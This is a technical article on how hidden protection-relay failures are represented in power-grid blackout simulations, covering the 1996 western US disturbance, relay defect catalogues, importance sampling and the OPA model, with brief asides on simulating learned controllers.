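# Hidden failures of protection relays in blackout models and what they teach about simulating opaque controllers

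## What is a protection relay, and when is its failure hidden?

A protection relay measures current and voltage on a piece of grid equipment. When it detects a fault, meaning a short circuit such as a power line arcing to a tree, it signals a circuit breaker to disconnect the equipment, which is called tripping it. A relay may go for months without having to trip anything, and some defects have no effect until a nearby disturbance makes the relay trip a healthy line. These defects are hard to find, and engineers call them hidden failures. They have contributed to several large blackouts, and since the 1990s researchers have tried to include them in computer models of how blackouts spread. This meant simulating devices whose wrong responses nobody had yet observed, and controllers that learn their behaviour from data pose the same problem.

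### How one lost line becomes two

A transmission grid is a mesh, and power divides among all the available paths, with more flowing where the impedance (the opposition to alternating current) is lower. When a line trips, its power moves to other lines almost at once. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 400 megawatts, carry 300 megawatts each from a power station to a city. If one trips, the other two carry 450 megawatts each and are overloaded. In a real network the effects reach much further. An article on cascading outages in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2020) describes the failure of essentially any line, except dead-end spurs, as linked to the failure of essentially every other line.

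Grid operators guard against this with the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to be able to lose any single element without overloading the rest. In the example, the three lines together may carry no more than 800 megawatts, so that any two can take the whole load. Control rooms check the rule with real-time contingency analysis, software that continuously simulates equipment failures using live data. The check is reliable only if the software is set up correctly. WECC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance*, a report from the reliability body for the western grid, describes a case where nobody had enabled the software's alarms and incorrect parameters were masking its results.

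A cascade is a sequence of outages in which each makes later ones more likely. The N-1 rule doesn't protect against a cascade if a second element drops out before operators have adjusted generation to cope with the loss of the first. If outages were independent, a second one so soon would be very unlikely, since a line that faults ten times a year has about a one in three million chance of faulting in any given second. But outages are not independent, because a fault on one line can set off a defective relay on the next. Barnes, Mate and Tabarez (2021) write in *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States Electrical Grid* that hidden failures are dangerous because they can take out several nearby elements together, which makes a cascade much more likely.

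### Dependability and security

The International Electrotechnical Vocabulary's entry for *incorrect operation of protection* (Electropedia, 1995) covers both "a failure to operate" and "an unwanted operation". American engineers call this misoperation. Dependability is a protection system's reliability in tripping when it should, and security is its reliability in not tripping when it shouldn't.

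Measures that reduce missed faults tend to increase wrong trips, and vice versa. Suppose a relay misses one in a hundred faults on its own line and wrongly trips that line for one in a hundred faults elsewhere, and that different relays' errors are independent. If two such relays can each open the breaker, the pair misses a fault only when both relays miss it, or once in 10,000 faults, but the rate of wrong trips almost doubles, to about two in a hundred. Three relays that trip only when at least two agree bring both error rates down to about three in 10,000, but require more equipment. *Using Fault Tree Analysis to Evaluate Protection Scheme Redundancy*, by Sandoval, Ventura Santana and colleagues, makes this comparison for transformers and generators, with costs. It also considers hidden failures and common-mode failures, where one cause disables several relays together. The arithmetic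 above omits both, which makes it inaccurate in practice.

Designers long favoured dependability because a fault that stays connected can wreck equipment and destabilise nearby generators, whereas a grid that meets the N-1 rule can lose one healthy line. *Hidden Failures in Protection Systems*, a Virginia Tech thesis by Elizondo de la Garza (2000), describes power systems as "biased towards dependability", so that some relay sooner or later clears every fault. This reasoning is sound in normal operation but weaker during a disturbance, which is when a hidden failure causes a wrong trip, because the healthy line may then be carrying power diverted from a line already lost.

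### How a defect stays hidden

A hidden failure is usually defined as "a permanent defect" that makes a relay or relay system "incorrectly and inappropriately remove" part of the circuit as a direct consequence of another switching event. *Case Studies*, by Gao, Thorp and Hou (2013), quotes this definition from *Expose Hidden Failures to Prevent Cascading Outages*, by Phadke and Thorp (1996), two pioneers of the subject. Elizondo de la Garza traces the same wording to Surachet Tamronglak's dissertation, *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures* (1994).

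The phrase "switching event" makes the definition narrower than engineers' use of "hidden failure". Phadke and Thorp also list nearby faults, overloads and reversed power flows among the conditions that expose a defect. An earlier report, Phadke, Horowitz and Thorp's *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies* (1995), defines the defect more loosely, as a failed component, an unsuitable setting or a wrong external connection. But it also requires the defect to start a cascading outage, which is too strict for most purposes, since a wrong trip on a lightly loaded day may do no harm.

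Whether a defect stays hidden depends on how the relay's parts are connected. Elizondo de la Garza describes a backup relay, which covers faults on the next line in case that line's own relays miss them. Its fault detector and timer are wired in series, so the breaker opens only when both contacts close. The timer gives the nearer relays time to act first. If the timer's contact sticks shut, nothing happens while the detector's contact is open, and the relay can remain in this state for years. When a fault then occurs on the next line, the detector operates as it should, and the backup relay trips its own healthy line with no delay. If a relay has only a single contact controlling the breaker and that contact sticks shut, the line trips immediately and the owner learns of the defect the same day.

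The fault on the next line is an exposure, meaning an occasion on which a hidden failure would act if present. A relay's region of vulnerability is the part of the grid where a disturbance would expose its defect. Tamronglak found that each way of failing has its own region, whose reach depends largely on the relay's settings. If the backup relay's detector responds to faults out to 120 percent of its own line's impedance, the stuck timer's region covers the first part of every line beyond the far end, up to a further 20 percent of that impedance. Other defects have no such clear boundary. Some relays cut off customers when the grid's frequency falls, and because frequency is nearly the same everywhere, the region for a stuck timer in one of them is practically the whole grid. Elizondo de la Garza prefers the term "condition of vulnerability" for such cases.

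Testing finds only some of these defects. Digital relays test themselves, and Gao and colleagues estimate that these self-tests are about 80 percent effective. The self-tests omit the output contacts and part of the input circuit, and they cannot check whether the settings suit the grid. Routine maintenance finds some of the defects that self-tests miss, but it also introduces new ones, for example when a technician forgets to return a test switch to its normal position. Gao and colleagues also say that digital relays tend to be "black boxes" that are harder to analyse than the electromechanical relays they replaced.

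### Three cases that are easy to confuse

A hidden failure is a defect that causes a relay to trip wrongly. In an unwanted correct operation, a relay with no defect measures accurately and trips as its settings require, but the trip makes the disturbance worse. In a failure to trip, the relay leaves the equipment connected despite a real fault.

Hidden failures are hard to distinguish from unwanted correct operations when a relay's settings are the cause. Some incorrect settings are clearly hidden failures. In August 1992, water from a fire hose caused a fault on a line in the Los Angeles area, and two backup relays disconnected lines serving Burbank. Elizondo de la Garza recounts that maintenance staff found the backup relays' delays set to 25 milliseconds instead of 167, which left the ordinary relays no time to clear the fault. In other cases, a relay has the setting its engineer intended,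 but that setting works badly in conditions nobody studied. Elizondo de la Garza counts these cases as hidden failures too, classing them as human negligence. It is more useful to keep them separate, because a modeller who knows the settings can calculate when a sound relay will trip, but can include an undiscovered defect only as a probability.

Elizondo de la Garza excludes failures to trip from hidden failures, reasoning that other relays will eventually clear the fault. Yet two of the ten hidden failures that the thesis catalogues from six disturbances are failures to act. Both involve remedial action schemes, automatic systems that disconnect generators or customers to save the rest of the grid. In Quebec in April 1988, after ice and snow had cut off a 3,200-megawatt power station, a faulty contact in a control centre blocked the signal to disconnect customers. No backup replaced the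 signal, and the whole system blacked out. The exclusion is therefore reasonable for line relays, which have backups, but doubtful for a remedial action scheme that has none.

### The disturbance of 2 July 1996

On the afternoon of 2 July 1996, two hidden failures and one correct but unwanted operation occurred within 24 seconds in the western United States. The Western Systems Coordinating Council, then the reliability body for the western grid, approved its report that September, and the Bonneville Power Administration (2023) released a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The Jim Bridger plant in Wyoming was sending about 2,000 megawatts west, mostly to Idaho and Utah, over three 345-kilovolt lines when one line sagged too close to a tree.

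| Seconds after the fault | Line | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Jim Bridger–Kinport | Relays detected a real fault and cleared it in a twentieth of a second |
| Under 0.1 | Jim Bridger–Goshen | A relay with a failed timer tripped a healthy line |
| 1.8 | Round Up–LaGrande | A relay with a corroded connection tripped a healthy line |
| 23.9 | Mill Creek–Antelope | A sound relay tripped on heavy load and low voltage |
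| 27.2 to 28.1 | Four Brownlee–Boise Bench lines | Relays tripped as voltage collapsed around Boise |
| 29.6 to 29.7 | California–Oregon Intertie (three lines) | Relays tripped on very low voltage |

The Goshen relay closely fits the definition of a hidden failure. Its timer had failed, but Elizondo de la Garza explains that the timer's output had no effect unless a separate fault detector also operated. The short circuit on the parallel line pushed enough current through the Goshen line to operate the detector. With two of the three lines gone, a remedial action scheme correctly shut down two of the plant's four generating units, which had been producing 1,040 megawatts, and generators across the West made up the difference. Flows into Idaho rose by about 300 megawatts on the 230-kilovolt lines from Oregon and Washington, and by another 400 on a 500-kilovolt line from Oregon.

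That rise in current exposed the second defect. At Round Up, in Oregon, corrosion under a crimped connector had cut off the voltage signal that normally kept part of the relay from operating. The relay still could not trip the line until a fault detector operated, and the extra current made it operate even though there was no short circuit on or near the line. Technicians had tested and calibrated the relay on 9 March, less than four months before, and the council's investigators concluded that routine maintenance would not have found the corrosion.

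The relay at Mill Creek, in Montana, was working properly. It was a backup relay that judged the distance to a fault from the ratio of voltage to current, so when voltage was low and current was high, an ordinary heavy load fell inside its tripping range. Elizondo de la Garza calls the trip "correct, but inappropriate". Voltages had kept falling after Round Up tripped, but according to the council, the rapid collapse around Boise and in southern Oregon began only after the Mill Creek line disconnected. Within about 35 seconds of the fault, the western grid had split into five islands. More than two million customers, about a tenth of those connected, lost power, though most had it back within half an hour.

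The hidden failure at Bridger turned an everyday fault into a double contingency, but it did not by itself make the grid too weak to withstand one. The council's task force thought that losing two Bridger lines and two generating units should not have interrupted any customer's supply. It named insufficient voltage support in Idaho and the Northwest as a primary reason that the disturbance spread, and admitted that nobody had studied that day's combination of heavy summer demand and large power transfers. Representatives of the North American Electric Reliability Council, who reviewed the event, noted that the operating policies of the time allowed some load to be shed after a double contingency, but not the complete shutdown that followed in Idaho.

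The next afternoon, the same line flashed over to the same tree, and the same relay wrongly tripped the Goshen line because engineers were still working out which device was at fault. Two generating units shut down again, but this time power transfers were lower and a generator in western Idaho that had been out of service was back. When voltage began to sag around Boise, Idaho Power's operators manually cut off some customers, and the disturbance stayed within their system. The relay's defect and the fault that exposed it were the same on both days, so they can't explain why the damage differed.

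Once engineers had traced the Goshen trip, they could name the failed part and the kind of current that would set it off again. A learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulation instead of from written rules, may have no identifiable failed part. Anyone simulating a system with such a controller must still decide which wrong responses to include, how often they occur and what triggers them. Can the methods engineers developed for relays help with those decisions when nobody can list the controller's failures in advance?

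## How did the first blackout models represent hidden failures?

The first blackout models to include hidden failures treated almost every relay alike. When a line tripped, each line connected to either end of it had a small chance of tripping wrongly, whatever type of relay protected it. These models grew out of much more detailed research. In *Analysis of power system disturbances due to relay hidden failures*, Tamronglak examined the relay schemes commonly used on transmission lines and worked out how each could fail unnoticed. Tamronglak, Horowitz and colleagues (1996) then brought the subject to protection engineers in *Anatomy of power system blackouts*, calling hidden failures the most troublesome of the protection failures that contribute to blackouts.

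### The catalogue of defects

Tamronglak took the logic diagram of each protection scheme, assumed that one component was stuck, and traced the consequences. A contact might stay open or closed regardless of what the relay measured, or a timer might ignore its delay. Tamronglak counted a defect as a hidden failure only if it left the breaker closed until a disturbance occurred elsewhere, and defined a separate region of vulnerability for each hidden failure.

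Small differences in design decide which defects stay hidden. Many lines have a relay at each end and a communication channel between them, because a single relay cannot reliably distinguish a fault at the far end of its line from one just beyond. In a scheme called directional comparison blocking, a relay that detects a fault outside the line signals the relay at the other end not to trip. The channel is silent the rest of the time, so a dead channel goes unnoticed until an outside fault occurs and the healthy line trips because no blocking signal arrives. Directional comparison unblocking instead sends a continuous blocking tone, so the owner knows immediately if the channel breaks, because the tone stops. But Barnes and colleagues point out that this scheme has hidden failures of its own, such as a receiver stuck on the unblocking signal.

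On 21 October 1995, a blocking-signal channel that nobody had turned on contributed to a real disturbance in the western grid. Elizondo de la Garza recounts that a fault struck the 345-kilovolt line between Springerville and Luna, and the neighbouring Hidalgo–Luna line opened at its Hidalgo end. Further outages followed, and customers lost 637 megawatts of supply.

Digital relays have removed some of the defects in the catalogue. The table gives examples from Barnes and colleagues.

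| Scheme | Hidden defect | What exposes it | In a digital relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup distance relay | Timer contact stuck closed | Fault on an adjoining line | There is no mechanical timer to stick |
| Directional comparison blocking | Detector for outside faults fails, or channel is dead | Fault just outside the line | The detector is unlikely to fail by itself |
| Directional comparison unblocking | Receiver stuck on the unblocking signal | Fault just outside the line | Monitoring can catch the constant signal |
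| Directional ground relay | Reference signal for direction lost | Fault behind the relay | Monitoring can miss a short in the transformer that supplies the signal |
| Differential relay | Restraint coil shorted | Heavy load, an outside fault, or switching on a transformer | There is no separate coil to short |

Elizondo de la Garza extended the catalogue from lines to generators, transformers, buses (the junctions where lines meet) and special protection schemes, and listed 33 ways faulty hardware could cause a hidden failure. Some simple overcurrent relays have no hidden hardware failures, because a single contact controls the breaker, but wrong settings can stay hidden in any scheme.

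Tamronglak also proposed a vulnerability index to rank the defects, based on how stable the grid remained after disturbances in each region of vulnerability. *Expose hidden failures to prevent cascading outages* suggested having computers supervise the relays with the highest scores, and a Virginia Tech thesis, *Hidden Failure in Protective Relays* (1998), simulated such a supervisor for one substation. Ranking individual relays doesn't show how one wrong trip leads to another, so the researchers needed to simulate whole cascades.

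### From a catalogue to a simulation

Bae and Thorp (1998) set out the procedure in *An Importance Sampling Application*, building on earlier work by Thorp, Phadke, Horowitz and Tamronglak. The simulation starts with a line tripping correctly to clear a fault. Every line that shares a bus with it is then exposed, and each exposed line trips wrongly with a given probability. The program recalculates the flows, finds the lines exposed by the latest trips, and repeats. It stops when no more lines trip or when a bus has lost all its lines, which Bae and Thorp counted as a blackout.

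The models also included generators. A generator supplies reactive power, which holds up the voltage, but only up to a limit. When demand for reactive power exceeded that limit, the generator's protection might trip it wrongly, and the trip exposed every line connected to its bus.

The exposure rule is much simpler than the catalogue's regions, which differ from one defect to the next. It treats a line as exposed after any trip at either end of it, but not after a line trip further away. On 2 July 1996 the rule would have exposed the Jim Bridger–Goshen line, because that line started from the same power station as the faulted line. It would have missed Round Up–LaGrande, where a rise in current set off the corroded relay although no neighbouring line had tripped.

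Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005), in *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances*, built the best-known version. They used a DC power flow, a linear approximation in which the flow on a line equals the difference in voltage angle between its ends divided by the line's reactance. It ignores voltage levels and reactive power, so it is fast to compute. Their program works as follows:

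1. Trip a randomly chosen line and recalculate the flows.
2. If any line is now above its limit, trip it.
3. If none is, find the lines connected to the last one that tripped, and work out each one's probability of a wrong trip.
4. Trip at most one of them. If several might trip, choose the one with the highest probability.
5. If the grid has split into islands, continue with each island separately.
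6. Where necessary, adjust generation and cut off the smallest amount of load that brings all flows within their limits.
7. Repeat until no more lines trip, then record the load lost, the order of the outages and the probability of that path.

The program trips one line at a time because the disturbance records showed cascades spreading in this way, with simultaneous trips rare.

### The probability of a wrong trip

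Let f be the flow on an exposed line divided by the line's limit. Chen and colleagues made the probability of a wrong trip low up to the limit and let it rise in a straight line to certainty at 1.4 times the limit. If p is the low value, this gives:

- p when f is 1 or less
- p + (1 − p)(f − 1)/0.4 when f is between 1 and 1.4
- 1 when f is 1.4 or more

Their standard value for p was 0.01, which gives an exposed line at 90 percent of its limit a 1 percent chance of tripping wrongly, and one at 120 percent a 50.5 percent chance.

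The sloping part of the curve may never have mattered. In the published procedure, the program trips overloaded lines first and considers exposed lines only when none are overloaded. Unless the overload limit in that check is higher than the limit in the curve, every exposed line falls on the flat part, where the probability is exactly p.

Chen and colleagues chose both p and the figure of 1.4, and acknowledge that they had no data on actual hidden failure probabilities. Bae and Thorp had used a different curve, in which the probability depended on the impedance the relay measured. This impedance falls as load rises. They chose a threshold of three times the setting of the relay's longest-reaching backup zone, and took that setting to be 250 percent of the line's impedance. In the run they tabulated, p was 0.09, nine times the value Chen and colleagues later used.

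Chen and colleagues roughly checked p against history. The western grid had about 150 major disturbances from 1984 to 1999, and each typically involved four or five unlikely relay failures. They assumed that a cascade could begin in any cycle of the alternating current, or 60 times a second. Dividing 150 by the 30 billion cycles in those 16 years gives about five in a billion. If that equals p to the fifth power, p is about 0.02, the same order of magnitude as 0.01. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumption about cycles. If a cascade could begin only once an hour, the same calculation would make p about 0.25.

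Chen and colleagues also changed how the model treated a line exposed several times in one cascade. Earlier versions drew a new random number at each exposure, so a relay with a p of 0.01 had almost a 5 percent chance of tripping wrongly over five exposures. They set the probability to zero after the first exposure. This better represents a permanent defect, since a relay that did not trip when a neighboring line tripped probably has no defect that such a trip would expose. But it excludes defects that only a later, heavier current would reveal.

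### Importance sampling

Large cascades need several unlikely events in a row, so a plain simulation almost never produces one. Bae and Thorp wanted estimates within 20 percent of the true probability, with 95 percent confidence. For an event of probability ρ, this takes about 100/ρ runs, or 100 million runs for a one-in-a-million blackout. Each run may also need several power flow calculations.

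Importance sampling, which *Anatomy of power system blackouts and preventive strategies* had already applied to relays, reduces this number. The modeller raises the probability of wrong trips so that cascades become common, then corrects for this by weighting each run by its true probability divided by its probability in the simulation. If a cascade is 1,000 times more likely in the simulation than in reality, each occurrence counts as one thousandth.

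Bae and Thorp illustrate the procedure on a small invented grid. Line 2 trips to clear a fault and exposes lines 1, 4, 9 and 19. Line 9 trips wrongly, which exposes lines 10 and 11, and lines 1 and 19 again. Lines 10 and 11 then trip wrongly, which disconnects a bus. The table shows the calculation with a true probability of 0.01 for each wrong trip and a raised probability of 0.5.

| Step | Trip wrongly | Stay connected | True probability | Raised probability |
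|---|---|---|---|---|
| After line 2 trips | 9 | 1, 4, 19 | 0.01 × 0.99³ = 0.0097 | 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 |
| After line 9 trips | 10, 11 | 1, 19 | 0.01² × 0.99² = 0.000098 | 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 |
| Whole cascade | 3 lines | 5 times | 0.00000095 | 0.0039 |

In 10,000 runs at the true probability, this cascade has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing even once. At the raised probability, it should appear about 39 times. Each appearance has a weight of 0.00000095/0.0039, or about 0.00024. Adding up 39 such weights and dividing by 10,000 gives the true probability, 0.00000095. Reaching Bae and Thorp's standard of accuracy for this cascade would take about 26,000 runs instead of 105 million.

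The same raised probability can make the estimate for a different cascade unreliable. Suppose one wrong trip is enough to cause a blackout, while 19 other exposed lines stay connected. The true probability of this cascade is 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.008, which makes it almost 9,000 times as likely as the cascade in the table. But when every exposed line has an even chance of tripping, the simulation produces it only about once in a million runs. In batches of 10,000 runs, about 99 batches out of 100 would miss it and estimate its probability as zero. In the remaining batch it would appear once with a weight of about 8,700, giving an estimate of 0.87. The average over very many batches is still correct, but no single batch gives a useful estimate. An estimate that depends on a few runs with very large weights is therefore unreliable, and it can look misleadingly steady when those runs happen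 to be missing.

Bae and Thorp also noticed that the choice of raised probabilities affected which cascades they found. To reduce this problem, they adopted a variant of the method that changed the raised probabilities at random, recorded each distinct cascade once, and added up the cascades' true probabilities. The sum can't exceed the model's true blackout probability, and it comes close if the runs have found all the important cascades.

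For a much larger grid, Wang and Thorp (2000), in *Enhancing Reliability of Power Protection Systems Economically in the Post-Restructuring Era*, replaced importance sampling with a random search. They needed only the cascades that contributed most to expected loss, which is the load lost in a cascade multiplied by the cascade's probability. Short cascades are more likely, but long ones lose more load, so the search concentrated on cascades of intermediate length and abandoned a path once it grew too long.

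None of these techniques corrects a wrong value of p, because p is part of every weight. If the true value were 0.02 instead of 0.01, the cascade in the table would be nearly eight times as likely.

### What the simulations found

Bae and Thorp applied their method to a simplified model of the western grid with 179 buses, 29 generators and 203 lines, loaded as on 12 December 1994. Starting from an outage of line 200, 1,000 runs produced 163 different cascades, seven of which accounted for nearly all of the blackout probability of 0.0104. The most likely cascade, in which lines 154 and 155 also tripped, had a probability of 0.0081. This is the chosen p, 0.09, squared because two lines tripped wrongly. With the later p of 0.01, it would have been 0.0001. The results are therefore more useful for comparing lines than for estimating how often blackouts happen.

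*Detecting and Improving the Vulnerable Links in the Power Network*, a follow-up study by Bae and Thorp, also compared lines. On a 39-bus model of New England with 34 lines, they halved the probability of hidden failure on one line at a time and recalculated the chance of a blackout. Improving line 31, 32 or 34 reduced that chance the most, and improving all three together reduced it further. No improvement to any line made blackouts more likely. Bae and Thorp also gave a proof that none could, assuming that a blackout is still a blackout if one more line trips. This assumption holds when a blackout means an isolated bus, because losing another line can't reconnect it.

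Wang and Thorp scaled the approach up to a model of New York with 2,935 buses and 6,571 lines. Using a cluster of 256 processors, they collected 41,053 simulated blackouts of more than 10 megawatts. They scored each relay by the expected loss from all the blackouts it took part in. With the highest score set to 1, two relays beside the Indian Point power plant scored 1.000 and 0.993, and the third-ranked relay scored only 0.122.

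They then asked which ten locations to upgrade if new relays would halve the probability of hidden failure. The best set included the two highest-ranked relays but not the third, and its lowest-ranked relay was twentieth. A likely reason is that highly ranked relays often take part in the same cascades, so upgrading one reduces the benefit of upgrading its neighbour.

Wang and Thorp caution that their scores may not reflect each relay's actual vulnerability, because they assumed that all relays were equally prone to hidden failure and that faults were equally common everywhere. Under those assumptions, the scores mainly measure a line's position in the network, so a badly maintained relay in an unremarkable place would rank low.

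Chen and colleagues were more interested in the sizes of blackouts than in particular lines. North American records showed that large blackouts were much more common than an exponential distribution would predict. Under that distribution, each additional 100 megawatts reduces the probability by the same factor, so very large blackouts practically never happen. The records looked more like a power law with an exponent between −1 and −2, in which a blackout twice as large is between half and a quarter as likely.

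On a standard 118-bus test grid, the model's expected losses began to rise sharply at a loading of about 0.79, where loading is the average ratio of line flow to line limit. The distribution of blackout sizes at that loading showed some sign of a power law, though over a short range because the grid was small. The distribution looked more exponential at loadings of 0.65 and 0.93. Chen and colleagues inferred that the real North American grid might be operating near a critical loading, and that lowering that loading could greatly reduce the risk of large blackouts.

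They also tried three other remedies, mainly on the 179-bus western grid:

- **Fewer hidden failures.** Lowering p on every line made large blackouts rarer, but the power law remained. They treated a cut from 0.02 to 0.005 on all lines as the best that an unlimited budget could achieve.
- **More spinning reserve**, which is spare capacity on generators already running. With reserves of 1 percent, the power law was still there. At around 20 percent, the distribution became more exponential. Chen and colleagues warn that if load keeps growing and the lines aren't upgraded, the benefit eventually disappears.
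- **Faster control.** Adjusting generation and load after every line trip, instead of after every fourth, reduced the expected loss by almost 60 percent.

In the model, better relays reduce the damage without changing the overall pattern, while enough reserve does change it. This is consistent with July 1996, when the same relay defect did far less harm on the second day because the grid was less stressed. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Chen and colleagues chose p partly by adjusting it until the exponent roughly matched the historical one, so that match does not independently test the model. They say the results reflect real grids qualitatively but not necessarily quantitatively. The model also uses a DC power flow, which leaves out voltage, so it could not have reproduced the collapse around Boise.

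### What the modeller has to know first

Bae and Thorp list four things a study of this kind needs before it starts: the backup and special protection devices on the grid, the hidden failures each can have, a definition of a blackout, and the faults most likely to begin one. An engineer can supply all four for well-understood relays. But the simulation barely uses the list of hidden failures, because it represents most of them with a single probability. The list mainly serves to justify the exposure rule, by showing that many defects act when something goes wrong nearby.

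A higher p can account for a defect missing from the model if the defect acts after a neighbouring line trips. If something else exposes the defect, the model gives the resulting cascade a probability of zero. Importance sampling can't fix this, because it generates unlikely cascades more often but never generates one with zero probability. The same would apply to a controller whose bad responses nobody had observed.

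The models also treat a lasting defect as a random event, drawn anew in each cascade. The Goshen relay's second wrong trip, on 3 July 1996, was almost certain once the same fault recurred, but such a model gives the repeat a 1 percent chance. Its averages over thousands of relays and many years may still be accurate, but it is a poor guide to the risk of another failure the day after a disturbance.

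Finally, the calculation multiplies the probabilities of separate wrong trips, which is valid only if the defects are independent. If the three wrong trips in the worked example are independent, their joint probability is 0.01³, or one in a million. But if a tenth of each relay's 1 percent comes from a setting mistake that all three share, the joint probability is at least one in a thousand, even though each relay is as reliable as before. Barnes and colleagues describe a trend towards installing identical relays, and note that even relays from different manufacturers often contain parts from the same suppliers. They still favour identical relays, because configuring several makes takes more work and leads to more wrong settings.

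## Where do relay failures appear in the OPA model?

In the OPA model, a relay failure can start a cascade, but the model doesn't represent relay failures separately as the cascade spreads. After the first outages, only lines loaded to their limits can trip, and a single probability covers every cause of disconnection, from relays to operators. OPA has no rule for one line's trip setting off a defective relay on a neighboring line, so it doesn't contain hidden failures as protection engineers define them.

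OPA is named after Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska. In *An initial model for complex dynamics in electric power system blackouts*, Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2001) built OPA to study a long series of blackouts, whereas Chen and colleagues' hidden failure model simulates single cascades on a fixed grid. The OPA team suspected that growing demand and engineers' improvements have opposite effects on the grid, and that the balance between them explains why blackouts of all sizes keep happening. OPA therefore has a fast part, which simulates at most one cascade a day, and a slow part, which changes the grid from one day to the next.

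### How OPA simulates one day

The fast part takes the day's peak load and works as follows:

1. Trip each line at random with a small probability, p0.
2. If a line has tripped or any limit is exceeded, calculate the flows with a DC power flow and adjust generation, and load if necessary, until everything is within its limits.
3. List the lines that were overloaded during this adjustment.
4. Trip each listed line with probability p1.
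5. If any line tripped, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The day counts as a blackout if the program cut off any load or if step 2 had no solution. Dobson and colleagues originally called the two probabilities h0 and h1 and let both rise with a line's loading, but kept them constant in their test.

Step 2 is called redispatch, and it represents operators changing the output of generators. The program uses linear programming, a method of finding the cheapest solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints. The cost to be minimised is:

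total change in generator output + 100 × total load cut off

The program must keep generation equal to load and every line and generator within its limit, while minimizing a total penalty. Moving 50 megawatts of production from one generator to another adds 100 to the penalty, because one goes down by 50 and the other goes up by 50. Cutting off 1 megawatt of load adds 101, with 100 for the lost load and 1 because some generator must also produce 1 megawatt less. The program will therefore move as much as 50 megawatts between generators to avoid cutting off 1 megawatt of load.

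The order of these steps is unrealistic for relays. A relay can trip a line in a fraction of a second, while operators need minutes to change generation. In OPA, however, the redispatch comes first and is always optimal. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that when a cascade spreads without operators acting, the calculated redispatch is less likely to represent what happens.

Redispatch also affects what "overloaded" means, because it keeps every flow within its limit. The lines at risk in step 4 are therefore at their limits, not above them. Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2002), in *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model*, counted a line as overloaded if its flow was within 1 percent of the limit. In the 2001 test, the starting limits were approximately the lines' 24-hour emergency ratings, which a line should be able to carry for a day. So p1 is not simply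 the chance that a properly working relay trips a line carrying a dangerously high current.

### How the grid changes between days

The slow part has two main rules. Every day, the model multiplies all loads by a growth factor of about 1.00005, which adds up to 1.8 percent a year, and adds random fluctuations. After a blackout, it multiplies the limit of every line that tripped or was overloaded by an upgrade factor, which was 1.005 in the 2001 test.

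Dobson and colleagues illustrate the result with a single line between a generator and a load, which trips whenever its flow exceeds its limit. If demand grows by 0.005 percent a day and each blackout leads to an upgrade of 0.5 percent, blackouts occur about every 100 days. With upgrades of 5 percent, demand still brings the line back to its limit but takes longer to do so, and blackouts occur about every 976 days.

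The upgrade factor represents new equipment, repairs, more frequent maintenance, changes in operating policy and new alarms or controls. If an engineer corrected a bad relay setting after a blackout, OPA would represent the correction as a small increase in a line's capacity.

Generation must also keep up with demand. In the first version, the generators' maximum output grew with the average load. In *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004) instead added capacity at randomly chosen generators whenever the spare margin fell below a threshold, if the nearby lines could carry the extra power. The 2001 version has no generator outages, so it could not have simulated the loss of the two units that a remedial action scheme shut down at Jim Bridger in July 1996.

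### What the overload-trip probability stands for

In the OPA model, p1 is the chance that an overloaded line trips partway through a cascade, which is broader than the chance of a hidden failure. In the original paper, Dobson and colleagues wrote that overloaded lines sometimes trip "either automatically or by operator action", and that at other times the overload is corrected and the line stays in service. On that description, p1 covers correct and incorrect relay trips, lines that operators open deliberately, and overloads that operators fail to relieve in time. It presumably also covers hot lines that sag into trees and trip automatically, though the paper doesn't mention line sag.

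Dobson and colleagues list "false line trips" among the causes of the initial outages in step 1 of the model, along with weather, operator error and substation fires. These outages are independent of each other, unlike hidden failures, which need another event to expose them.

In 1996, the Goshen line tripped wrongly after a fault on the Kinport line. With the 2001 value of p0, OPA would lose both lines at the start of a given day with a probability of 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Otherwise, the Goshen line could trip only if the diverted power took it to its limit. With a hidden failure probability of 1 percent, as in Chen and colleagues' model, the chance of the Kinport line tripping and the Goshen line following is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, ten times OPA's chance of losing both at the start of the day.

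Later work on OPA treats p1 as a number to fit. In 2019, Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues explained in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network* that the real-world counterpart of p1 combines several factors, so it is hard to measure directly. They adjusted p1 within a plausible range until the model's output matched records of real outages. Some of those outages presumably involved defective relays, so the fitted value may include part of their effect. But the model spreads that effect over all lines at their limits, whatever the state of their relays.

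The typical values have changed considerably:

| Parameter | 2001 | 2002 and 2004 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in demand | About 2% a year | 1.8% a year | About 2% a year |
| Upgrade factor after a blackout | 1.005 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.07 |
| p0, initial outage of a line | 0.001 | 0.0001 in one set of runs | 0.00005 to 0.000005 |
| p1, trip of an overloaded line | 0.3 | Usually 0.1 to 1 | 0.03 to 0.003 |

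The 2019 probabilities are ranges because Carreras and colleagues made both inversely proportional to the number of lines in the network model. They had three models of the same western grid, and p1 was about 3 percent in the one with 2,114 lines and 0.3 percent in the one with 22,113. Carreras and colleagues maintain that p1 is not arbitrary and call it "a poorly determined physical parameter". But a relay's real chance of tripping doesn't depend on how many other lines a modeller includes, so p1 is difficult to compare with anything measured on a relay.

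Even then, the largest network didn't match the records until they divided p1 by another ten for lines in tree-like parts of the grid, where there is no alternative path. They did this because of how the model upgrades lines, rather than because of protection. Losing such a line always cuts off some customers, so with the higher p1 the model would upgrade these lines too often.

Carreras and colleagues said in 2004 that the fast part doesn't try to capture the details of protection systems or human factors. Dobson (2012) gave a talk at the Santa Fe Institute titled *How can we model power systems for cascading blackouts?* and answered the question in the subtitle: "considerable complications, cutting corners, and validation with data!" The simplification is reasonable for studying how often large blackouts happen over decades. It is much less suitable for studying what better relays would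 achieve, because lowering p1 also represents quicker operators.

### Critical loading

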